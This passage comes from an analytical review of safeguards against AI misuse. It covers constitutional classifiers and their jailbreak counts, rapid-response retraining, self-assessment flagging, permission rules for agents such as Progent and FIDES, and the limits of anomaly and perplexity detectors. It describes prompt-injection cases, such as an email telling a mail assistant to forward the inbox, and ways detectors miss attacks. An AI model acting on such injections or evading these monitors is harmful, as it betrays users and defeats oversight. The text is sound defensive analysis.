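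When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. About 5.5 per cent of traffic reaches the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with its predecessors, including their rebuilt version of the first generation. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

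| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system is certainly cheaper, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker because the counts are so small. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and testers would find one or none about 48 per cent of the time. At the first generation's rate, they would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Nobody found a universal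 jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. For the two-stage system, nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's level of detail, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent measured in 2025. The drop is about a third compared with the rebuilt first generation, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05 per cent is a low rate for real traffic. It was measured over a month in which the classifiers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations without blocking anything. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would refuse about 500 of them. The classifiers cover only chemical,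 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each further family of harms would add refusals.

### Updating a description

A threat detector can learn from an attack once somebody has noticed it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested how few examples this takes. They had a language model turn a handful of observed jailbreaks into many similar ones, then trained a guard model on the enlarged set. When they used one observed example of each technique, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for those techniques and more than 15 for unfamiliar variants. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only modestly.

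By 2025, Anthropic had made rapid response part of its plan for safeguarding models that might help with dangerous weapons. A case from June 2026 gives some idea of how fast such a response can be and what drawbacks it can have. Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, and the US government placed export controls on it in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access, trained a new classifier and restored the model within three weeks. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The public could not use the model in the meantime, so the case is weak evidence about how well a repair works while attackers still have access.

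Defenders can also try to find new attacks before attackers do. Anthropic set a goal for its automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers to at least match the combined findings of everyone in its reward programme. In October 2026, the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the system had met this goal, by Anthropic's own assessment.

Written categories also let people find the rule behind a false alarm and change it. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the system switched to a less capable model when the article's writer asked "What is protein?" Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)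 reports about 85 per cent fewer of these switches in the company's tests. It says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no recall figure, so some of the improvement could have come from missing more harmful requests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that a later update could also cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60 per cent for some users.

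Rewriting the rules does not settle every case. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine developer and someone building a weapon may ask the same question. Anthropic still blocks professional work in virology and toxicology for this reason, and plans to give vetted researchers separate access. In terms of the likelihood ratio, such questions are common both in attacks and in specialists' harmless requests, and a better description of the topic cannot separate the two.

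### Harms that nobody foresaw

Supporters of anomaly detection can reply that threat detection still depends on someone foreseeing the category of harm. Constitutional classifiers can recognise a new disguise for a request about nerve agents because someone listed nerve agents as dangerous. A harm missing from the constitution produces no training examples, so the classifier is not trained to flag it. Faster updating does not help until someone recognises the harm.

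Anthropic published four categories for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk activities and low-risk activities that serve both attackers and defenders, and benign uses such as debugging. It also listed topics that these classifiers do not cover, including cheating in games and scams that involve no malicious software. Anthropic left these out deliberately, and other classifiers handle some of them. If it had left out a topic by oversight, these classifiers would not cover that topic either, and nobody would know to build another one for it.

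The reply is weaker than the original objection to lists of attacks. There are far fewer categories of harm than ways of asking for harmful help, and the categories change more slowly. An attacker can invent a new cipher in an afternoon, but new ways of causing mass casualties are rare. For the gravest harms, which experts have studied for decades, a written list may be close to complete. A list for AI agents is much less likely to be complete, because their mistakes depend on the particular files, accounts and instructions they work with.

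A description can also be so general that it names no category at all. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds, using an instruction along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

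That last finding is the best answer to the objection that threat detectors find only the threats somebody has listed. The 78 per cent figure is less relevant because it measures agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both miss does not lower it. Self-assessment also has limits as a safeguard. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that Claude flags conversations for later review without blocking them, and that it can miss harm when users deliberately try to evade detection. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer may well also lead it to judge the answer safe.

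A guard model that is asked a general question relies on what it has learned about harm, instead of on the foresight of whoever writes the categories. That knowledge probably covers many dangers that no one at the company has thought of, because people have written about so many. It helps less with harms that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a deleted folder held the only copy of its contents. How often guard models catch failures unlike their training examples has to be measured, and is discussed under "Whether anomaly detectors catch failures that nobody listed".

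## The case for writing down what is permitted

Guard models depend on somebody foreseeing the harm, and anomaly detectors depend on the harm looking unusual. A third approach, which requires neither, is to write down what a program may do and have the guard stop everything else.

The principle is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Under this principle, a system refuses every request that no rule permits. Their argument is mostly about what the designers of a large system will overlook. If they forget to grant a permission, a legitimate user is soon refused and complains. If they forget a prohibition, the system allows something it should not, which may go unnoticed because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper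 access.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed seven other principles, two of which matter here. "Least privilege" means that each program and user should hold only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, so it helps even with an agent that nobody has attacked. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access.

### From permissions to intrusion detection

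Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997) detected intrusions by comparing a running program with a written description of what it should do, a method called specification-based detection. Like Forrest and colleagues, they worked on Unix programs that run with administrator privileges. The UC Davis project page *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* describes the flaws in these programs as numerous and often hard to find. Someone writing a specification doesn't have to find these flaws, as someone writing a signature would, but does have to know what the program is for.

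Forrest and colleagues attacked a printing program. A specification for that program might let it read the user's document and write only to the folder where print jobs wait. The attack made the program overwrite a file of the attacker's choice, which would have broken that rule immediately. The learned baseline ignored file names, so it could not have used this evidence.

A breach of a rule is easier to act on than a high anomaly score because the rule's author, like a signature's author, has already decided what an alert means. The guard can block the action and give the reason, and the operator doesn't need to choose a threshold.

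A system that checks actions against written rules never raises an alarm just because an action is rare. If an accounting program exports the full ledger only once a year, in December, an anomaly detector whose baseline was collected in spring may flag the export. A rule that permits the export applies all year. A rule can also forbid common behavior, such as emailing passwords, which will count as normal in a learned baseline if half the staff routinely do it.

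Written rules still block harmless work when a permission is missing and allow harmful actions when a permission is too broad. They can also miss trouble that an anomaly detector would notice. For example, a simple specification would probably not have flagged the endless forwarding loop in the experiment by Forrest and colleagues, because a mail program is allowed to forward mail.

### A mail assistant

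Permission rules suit AI agents because agents affect the outside world through tool calls, which have a fixed form. Each call consists of a tool name and a set of arguments, and a guard can check both without interpreting the surrounding text. Suppose a company gives its staff a mail assistant with the following rules.

| Tool | Permitted when |
|---|---|
| Read email | Always |
| Write a draft | Always |
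| Send email | Every recipient is in the user's address book |
| Any other tool | Never |

An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the attacker's address. When the user asks for a summary of recent mail, the assistant tries to follow the instruction. The guard blocks the forwarding because the attacker's address is not in the address book. Because the guard does not check for attacks, the wording of the instruction makes no difference.

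The last row of the table is essential. If the assistant could add contacts, the attacker would tell it to add the address first and then send the email. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this problem. To know whether someone can read a file, one must also check whether they can change the file's permissions, and then whether they can change who is allowed to change those permissions.

The same rules obstruct a user who asks the assistant to email a new plumber for a quote. The plumber isn't in the address book, so the assistant can only leave a draft for the user to send. This is a small nuisance for most people, but a sales team that writes mainly to strangers would get little use from the assistant. The company could permit replies to anyone who has written to the user, but that would let the attack through, because the attacker has also written to the user.

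Some harmful acts stay within the rules. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a salary review to Anna, meaning a colleague in human resources, but the assistant picks an Anna who works for a client. The client's Anna is in the address book, so the guard permits the call and the salary review is sent outside the company.

### Writing rules for each task

A fixed set of rules has to permit whatever any task might need, so the mail assistant can send email even when the user has asked only for a summary. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a new set of rules for each task. The model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task requires, with limits on their arguments.

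An ordinary program then checks every tool call. It finds the rules for that tool, applies any that forbid the call, and looks for one that allows it. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

Agents often discover what they need only after starting a task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules permit only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The attack fails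 because the rules still don't permit sending email.

An attacker could also try to influence the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the rules P permit, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that they permit nothing new. A solver, a program that determines whether a logical statement holds in every case, checks this for all possible arguments. Any expansion needs approval, which can come from a person or an automatic setting. In the tests, only 6 per cent of updates were expansions.

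Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, three classifiers trained to recognise prompt injections missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

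These results are good, but they are weaker evidence for strict enforcement than they seem. In the main tests, the system approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, which makes the low attack rate more impressive. But it also means the check on expansions stopped nothing, so the 1.0 per cent rate depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Shi and colleagues also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because a booking at either hotel would comply with the rules.

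Having a model write the rules saves work but gives up part of the original idea, that people decide what is normal. TraceAegis goes further and derives rules automatically from recorded agent runs. This depends on whether the behaviour of AI agents is regular enough to model.

### Rules on where data may flow

The mail assistant sent the salary review to the wrong Anna because its rules checked the recipient but not the email's contents. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and checking them before the data goes anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft that works this way.

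One label lists the people who may read an item. When the agent combines two items, only people who may read both can receive the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both can go only to Ben and Carla. If the label on the salary review restricts it to human resources, the guard will not let the assistant send it to a client.

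Another label records whether an item comes from a trusted source. Once a language model has read untrusted text, FIDES treats everything the model produces as untrusted, because it is hard to tell which parts of the input influenced the output. A rule can then permit a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to take it was based entirely on trusted material.

Applied directly, this rule would make a mail assistant almost useless, since it could not send anything after reading an email from outside. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planning model receives a placeholder and can call a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the hidden text. It then sends the summary without reading it. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient depend only on the user's request.

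The strict rule blocks legitimate tasks in which the next step depends on what the email contains, such as checking for a meeting request and, if there is one, adding it to the calendar. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule if the second model can answer only yes or no. A one-bit answer is too short to contain an injected instruction, although an attacker could still cause a false "yes".

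On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without rules, and none succeeded once the guard enforced the rules. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking. The last row is a simple average of the four environments.

| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
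| Mail, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same rules. But for an operator who has no rules now, the completion rate would fall from about 84 to 50 per cent. Some of this loss occurs because GPT-4o confuses the placeholders or makes unnecessary calls, and a better model reduces it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent. The rules cause other losses, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

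The figure of zero successful attacks also has two qualifications. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a real operator would have to decide which sources to trust without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's scoring by hand and removed cases it had counted as successful attacks. Some were calls the guard had blocked, but others were actions the rules permitted or attacks that only changed the text of an answer. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, though some may still have had an effect.

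Even perfect labels do not stop every leak. The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but the agent's choice of action can also reveal information. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only if a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount. The email may contain nothing from the budget, but the supplier can still infer that the budget exceeds that amount.

### What is hard to write down

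Rules take work to write, and people get them wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to make errors whenever they had to translate their idea of protection into a very different language. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on the same grounds, because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and writing these by hand is error-prone. Progent includes tools that find badly formed or overlapping rules, but they cannot check whether a valid rule matches what its writer intended. The rules also need updating when the agent gets a new tool.

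Every call must also pass through the guard. Progent is easy to install as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, but calls to the agent's built-in tools can bypass it. Covering those tools requires changing the agent's code.

The approach works best when an agent has a narrow job. A basic mail assistant needed only four rows, but a coding agent often has a tool that runs any command, and that command can contain a whole program. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests also lets it run any code in those tests, which the agent may have written itself. The operator can still set outer limits, such as blocking network access and forbidding changes outside the project folder. These limits prevent some serious harm, but the agent could still delete the only copy of last month's results if it were in that folder.

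Permitted free text is even harder to specify. A message of 20 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, can take 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but nobody could list the acceptable ones. Shi and colleagues leave attacks on an agent's text outside Progent's scope. FIDES has a similar gap. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the second model to produce an empty summary. The assistant sends the summary to the right person through a permitted call, and that person never learns what the emails contained. A stricter rule could require every word of the summary to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant could not summarise mail from strangers.

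A chatbot without tools produces only text, so there are no tool calls for permission rules to check. Its operator can write a rule such as "answer only questions about our products", but determining what each question is about requires a classifier, which brings back thresholds and false alarms. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers already combine written rules with a trained model in roughly this way.

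## Whether attacks look unusual

A guard that classifies free text can detect attacks only by how they differ from ordinary use. The size of those differences limits how accurate any detector can be, even if its builder knows the exact probability of every attack and every normal prompt.

### A limit on every detector

As before, let p₀(x) be the probability of a case x under normal use and p₁(x) its probability under attack. Let A be the set of cases that raise an alarm. Recall is the total of p₁ over A, and the false positive rate is the total of p₀ over A. Subtracting one from the other gives

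recall − false positive rate = Σ (p₁(x) − p₀(x)), summed over the cases in A.

A case that is more common among attacks than in normal use increases this sum, and a case that is less common reduces it. The sum is therefore largest when A contains exactly the cases for which p₁(x) is greater than p₀(x). Statisticians call that largest value the total variation distance, D. It is 0 when attacks and normal use have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. For any detector,

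recall ≤ false positive rate + D.

If D is 0.3 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent, no detector can catch more than 31 per cent of attacks. Catching 95 per cent would mean flagging at least 65 per cent of harmless prompts. In the earlier example, questions about purifying a restricted chemical made up 59 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless prompts. D is therefore 0.58, and a detector that flags only those questions reaches the limit.

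Detectors often do much worse than the limit suggests. Suppose half of normal prompts are about work and half are about hobbies, 80 per cent of attacks are about work, and attacks about each subject are otherwise indistinguishable from normal prompts. D is again 0.3. But to keep the false positive rate at 1 per cent, the detector can flag only one work prompt in 50, which catches 1.6 per cent of attacks. It can catch close to 31 per cent only if the difference is concentrated in some of the attacks, for example if 30 per cent are unlike anything in normal traffic and the rest are indistinguishable from it.

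D also depends on what the detector examines. Embeddings of the prompt, and the activations a model computes while reading it, come entirely from the prompt, so they cannot contain a difference that the prompt lacks, although they may make existing differences easier to find. Examining the response or the rest of the session adds information and can increase D.

Attackers try to reduce D. They could bring it to zero by sending only what ordinary users send, but most of those prompts would not help them. Supporters and critics of anomaly detection disagree mainly about how closely an attack can imitate ordinary use and still work.

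### Why low probability is a poor test

An anomaly detector has no access to p₁, so it cannot compute the best set A. It can instead flag cases that are improbable under normal use, but this can fail no matter how accurate its model of normal use is.

The biased coin from the discussion of typical sets shows one way an odd input can escape a rule that flags improbable ones. With a 90 per cent chance of heads, the probability of 1,000 heads in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁶, while any particular sequence with 900 heads has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹. The rule would treat 1,000 heads as the most normal result, although anyone who saw it would suspect the coin. The same can happen with text. A sentence repeated 50 times is very predictable to a language model, so it gets a low perplexity, but hardly any customer would send it.

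In a well-known example, an image model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can assign higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to its training photographs. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attributed such failures to the difference between the most probable inputs and the typical ones. They proposed flagging inputs with unusually high or unusually low probability, which caught several of the difficult cases.

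Le Lan and Dinh (2021) made a more general objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Densities change when someone expresses the same data in different units, as in the earlier example of word counts and their logarithms. An extreme example is replacing each prompt's length with its percentile among normal prompts, which spreads normal prompts evenly between 0 and 100. Every length then has the same density, so the rule cannot rank them. Flagging densities that are too high also fails, because every prompt has the typical density. A detector therefore works only if its designer chooses measurements on which attacks stand out.

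### Perplexity filters

Fluency is one such measurement. In 2023, researchers published an automated method for finding strings of characters that made language models comply with harmful requests. The strings looked like gibberish, which suggested that a simple fluency check could catch them.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) scored prompts with GPT-2, an older language model, and found that these strings had extremely high perplexity. But ordinary prompts varied so much that a simple threshold produced many false alarms. Training a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length largely solved this problem. Because the classifier learned from examples of attacks, the improved filter was partly a threat detector.

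In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested filters that scored either the whole prompt or short stretches of it. These filters also caught the machine-generated strings but rejected some harmless requests, and they don't catch attacks written in ordinary language.

This history only weakly supports the claim that attacks have to be unusual. The gibberish came from one method of finding attacks, and catching it with a filter is little evidence that attacks people write by hand also look unusual.

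### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly and colleagues look for unusual meaning instead of unusual wording. They took roughly 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations for AI assistants, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. They state that this baseline contains no harmful or toxic examples. However, their appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and they say that even its preferred answers contain extensive toxic content.

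The method uses three embedding models. In each embedding, it draws a ball around every safe text, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour. It also draws a ball around each new text, just large enough to reach the k-th nearest text in the same batch of new texts. It then computes four measures.

| Measure | Value for a new text |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the text lies inside any safe text's ball, otherwise 0 |
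| Density | Number of safe texts whose balls contain it, divided by k times the number of safe texts |
| Recall | Share of safe texts that lie inside its own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if its own ball contains any safe text, otherwise 0 |

Precision and recall have different meanings here from those they have in scoring a detector.

Suppose the embeddings are positions on a line, with four safe texts at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k is 1. Each safe text then has a ball of radius 1. A new text at 1.5 lies inside two of these balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4. A new text at 9 lies inside none, so its precision and density are both 0.

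The other two measures depend on what else is in the batch. If the batch also contains a text at 9.2, the text at 9 gets a ball of radius 0.2. No safe text lies inside it, so recall and coverage are both 0. If the batch contains only the texts at 1.5 and 9, the ball around 9 has a radius of 7.5 and contains the safe texts at 2 and 3. Recall rises to 2/4 and coverage to 1. The text at 9 therefore looks more normal when the batch has no similar text.

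Ganguly and colleagues compute four measures in each of three embeddings, which gives 12 numbers per text. They fit a model to these numbers for safe texts only and flag new texts that fit it badly. One version uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), and the other uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions.

They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the measures distinguish safe from harmful distributions as the number of texts grows. For example, the average coverage of attacks approaches

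1 − E[exp(−λk · p₀(x)/p₁(x))],

where λ is the number of safe texts per new text and E is an average over attacks. In the example of work and hobbies, with k = 5 and λ = 1, average coverage is 99.3 per cent for normal prompts and 96.5 per cent for attacks. A few thousand prompts would be enough to reveal that difference. But most attacks would still have a coverage of 1, like nearly all normal prompts, so the measure would not reveal which prompts were attacks. The proof concerns whole distributions and does not loosen the limit on judging individual prompts.

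### Its results and claims

The table gives results for the one-class SVM version alongside the lowest FPR@95 among the other methods that Ganguly and colleagues tested. The Perspective API is an online service that rates text for toxicity. PolyGuard and Llama Guard are guard models, and FDBD is an older anomaly detector.

| Benchmark | Harmful text | AUROC | FPR@95 | Lowest FPR@95 of another method |
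|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social-media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | Hateful and offensive posts | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | Toxic online comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 0.862 | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard) |
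| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard) |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful instructions | 0.759 | 68.0% | 71.0% (FDBD) |
| BeaverTails | Questions on 14 kinds of harm | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The detector is excellent on abusive posts but little better than chance on XSTest. It is designed to find atypical inputs, yet it scores many harmful requests as typical, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial prompts are unusual by definition.

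Some of the headline comparisons also look better than the full results. Ganguly and colleagues compare their 2.0 per cent on OffensEval and 3.5 per cent on Davidson with 75.2 and 61.7 per cent for "the best baseline". Those baseline figures belong to the guard model DuoGuard, but the Perspective API did better on both benchmarks. Compared with the Perspective API, the reduction is about 26-fold instead of 37-fold on OffensEval, and about threefold instead of 18-fold on Davidson. The Perspective API also beats the new detector on Civil Comments, although Ganguly and colleagues write that their method outperforms every baseline on all six toxicity benchmarks. On HarmBench, the better result comes from a version of Llama Guard that gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

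The published FPR@95 figures probably don't follow the usual definition, although Ganguly and colleagues say they do. In one test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, they report 4.35 per cent. That matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the figure of 22.17 per cent matches 133 of the toxic prompts, but no whole number of the safe ones. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that get through when 95 per cent of safe prompts pass.

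On that reading, the detector misses 58.5 per cent of HarmBench's requests at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. One advantage of the method is that an operator can set such a threshold with safe prompts alone. However, Ganguly and colleagues also claim a 75 per cent reduction in wrongful refusals, based on OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. If the threshold always passes 95 per cent of safe prompts, every method wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, and the figures compare only how many toxic prompts each method misses.

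AUROC is the same on either reading, and so is the lower limit that each result places on D. On HarmBench, recall minus the false positive rate is 36.5 percentage points either way, so the distance between the safe prompts and HarmBench's requests is at least about 0.37. Llama Guard's result raises this lower limit to 0.59, so the new detector missed differences that were present in the text.

The method's success on abusive posts depends heavily on the choice of embedding model and on the use of recall and coverage. With a larger embedding model, FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2 to 41 per cent, although Ganguly and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of embedding. When they left out recall and coverage, FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6 per cent to between 21 and 35 per cent.

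Recall and coverage are the measures that depend on the rest of the batch. A benchmark supplies hundreds or thousands of harmful texts at once, so each has similar texts nearby. An operator may receive a single attack among many ordinary requests, and the detector may then do worse, as in the example with the text at 9. Ganguly and colleagues ran their detector inside a working text generator, in batches of 32 requests. They report that it added 1.5 to 6 per cent to the running time, but they do not report its accuracy in that test.

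### Harm or the source of the text

For most of these benchmarks, the safe examples come from instructions to AI assistants and the harmful ones from somewhere else. OffensEval's posts, for example, come from social media, so a detector that flagged every social-media post, friendly or abusive, would get an excellent score. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test harmless posts from the same source, and Ganguly and colleagues report no such test.

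The same problem affects their evidence that the method works across subjects and languages. They report an AUROC of 0.998 for harmful texts about human resources, but the safe texts in that test were general prompts. An ordinary question about parental leave might look just as unusual as the harmful texts. They also found consistent performance in more than a dozen languages, but did not show that harmless questions in those languages would pass. On the WildGuardMix benchmark, they counted a prompt as harmful if its label was either "harmful" or "adversarial", so flagging a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak would count as a successful detection.

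One test used 46 harmful requests that attackers had worded like a student's questions to make them look innocent. The detector still separated them from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. This could mean that harmful intent is detectable even in polite questions. However, all 46 requests came from a single attack method and the safe prompts came from the Dolly dataset, so the detector may have recognised the method's style instead. Testing it on harmless study questions written in the same style would have distinguished between these explanations.

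Differences of subject are easy to detect. When Ganguly and colleagues treated mathematics problems as normal and texts on philosophy or cooking as outliers, nearly every method did extremely well, including methods that had failed on harmful text. But a simple nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR@95 of 90 per cent on OffensEval, so the source of a post is not obvious from distance alone. The batch measures may detect the source more easily, because they respond to anything the harmful texts share, including their source.

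In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this problem directly, using classifiers that learn from both safe and harmful examples. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, many of which contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A classifier could identify from a model's activations which dataset a prompt came from, with 96.6 per cent accuracy. For the datasets with only one kind of prompt, identifying the dataset is enough to classify the prompt correctly as harmful or harmless.

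Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, then tested a harm detector on each dataset after training it on all the others. AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912. The detector recognised only 42.8 per cent of HarmBench's requests when that dataset was left out of training, and it wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron when those were left out. Results for unseen datasets also varied greatly between models. On one benchmark of attacks against agents, recall was 98.9 per cent with activations from one model and zero with those from another.

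The information about source was difficult to remove. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Deleting the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset made harm detection slightly worse on average, which suggests that information about source and information about harm overlap. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the result.

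*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses several of the datasets that Ganguly and colleagues used. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases separated most pairs of safe and harmful datasets with over 95 per cent accuracy. Word counts can reflect harm as well as a dataset's source, because harmful requests use words such as "bomb", so the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

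Classifiers trained on the original prompts' activations still flagged between 63 and 92 per cent of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The classifiers had evidently learned how requests in those datasets were worded, but GPT-4o's phrasing may have made the rewrites resemble the safe datasets, so the recovery does not show exactly which features mattered. The classifiers also used cues other than wording, since Wang, Wei and colleagues found that 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process, raised false alarms.

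A one-class detector trains only on safe data, so it can't memorise harmful datasets. But it learns to accept whatever resembles its training data, so it is probably at least as likely as a detector trained on both kinds of data to flag safe inputs because they come from an unfamiliar source. The best check is to test it on safe and harmful examples from the same collection.

Ganguly and colleagues did this with OR-Bench, building the baseline from its safe prompts and reaching an AUROC of 0.934 against its toxic ones. This is better evidence that the detector can respond to harm than any result from the tests on social-media posts. But when they used the preferred answers in hh-rlhf as the baseline and the rejected answers as the harmful set, every method did about as well as guessing. They attribute this to toxic content in the preferred answers, which is plausible. A rejected answer may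 also just be less helpful than the preferred one, so this result is weak evidence about whether the methods detect harm.

In *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026) also compare safe and unsafe text within single collections. They fit one model to predict how the embedding changes from token to token in safe text, and another to do the same for unsafe text. A new text gets the label of whichever model predicts it better. Using only the prompts from BeaverTails, accuracy was between 62 and 77 per cent, far below the near-perfect scores common when safe and harmful examples come from different datasets.

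Even that comparison is imperfect, because BeaverTails labels whole exchanges. A harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe, so a detector that reads only the question can't get every label right. The result probably understates how different harmful questions look. The detector was also trained on both safe and unsafe examples, so a one-class detector might do worse.

### Which attacks stand out

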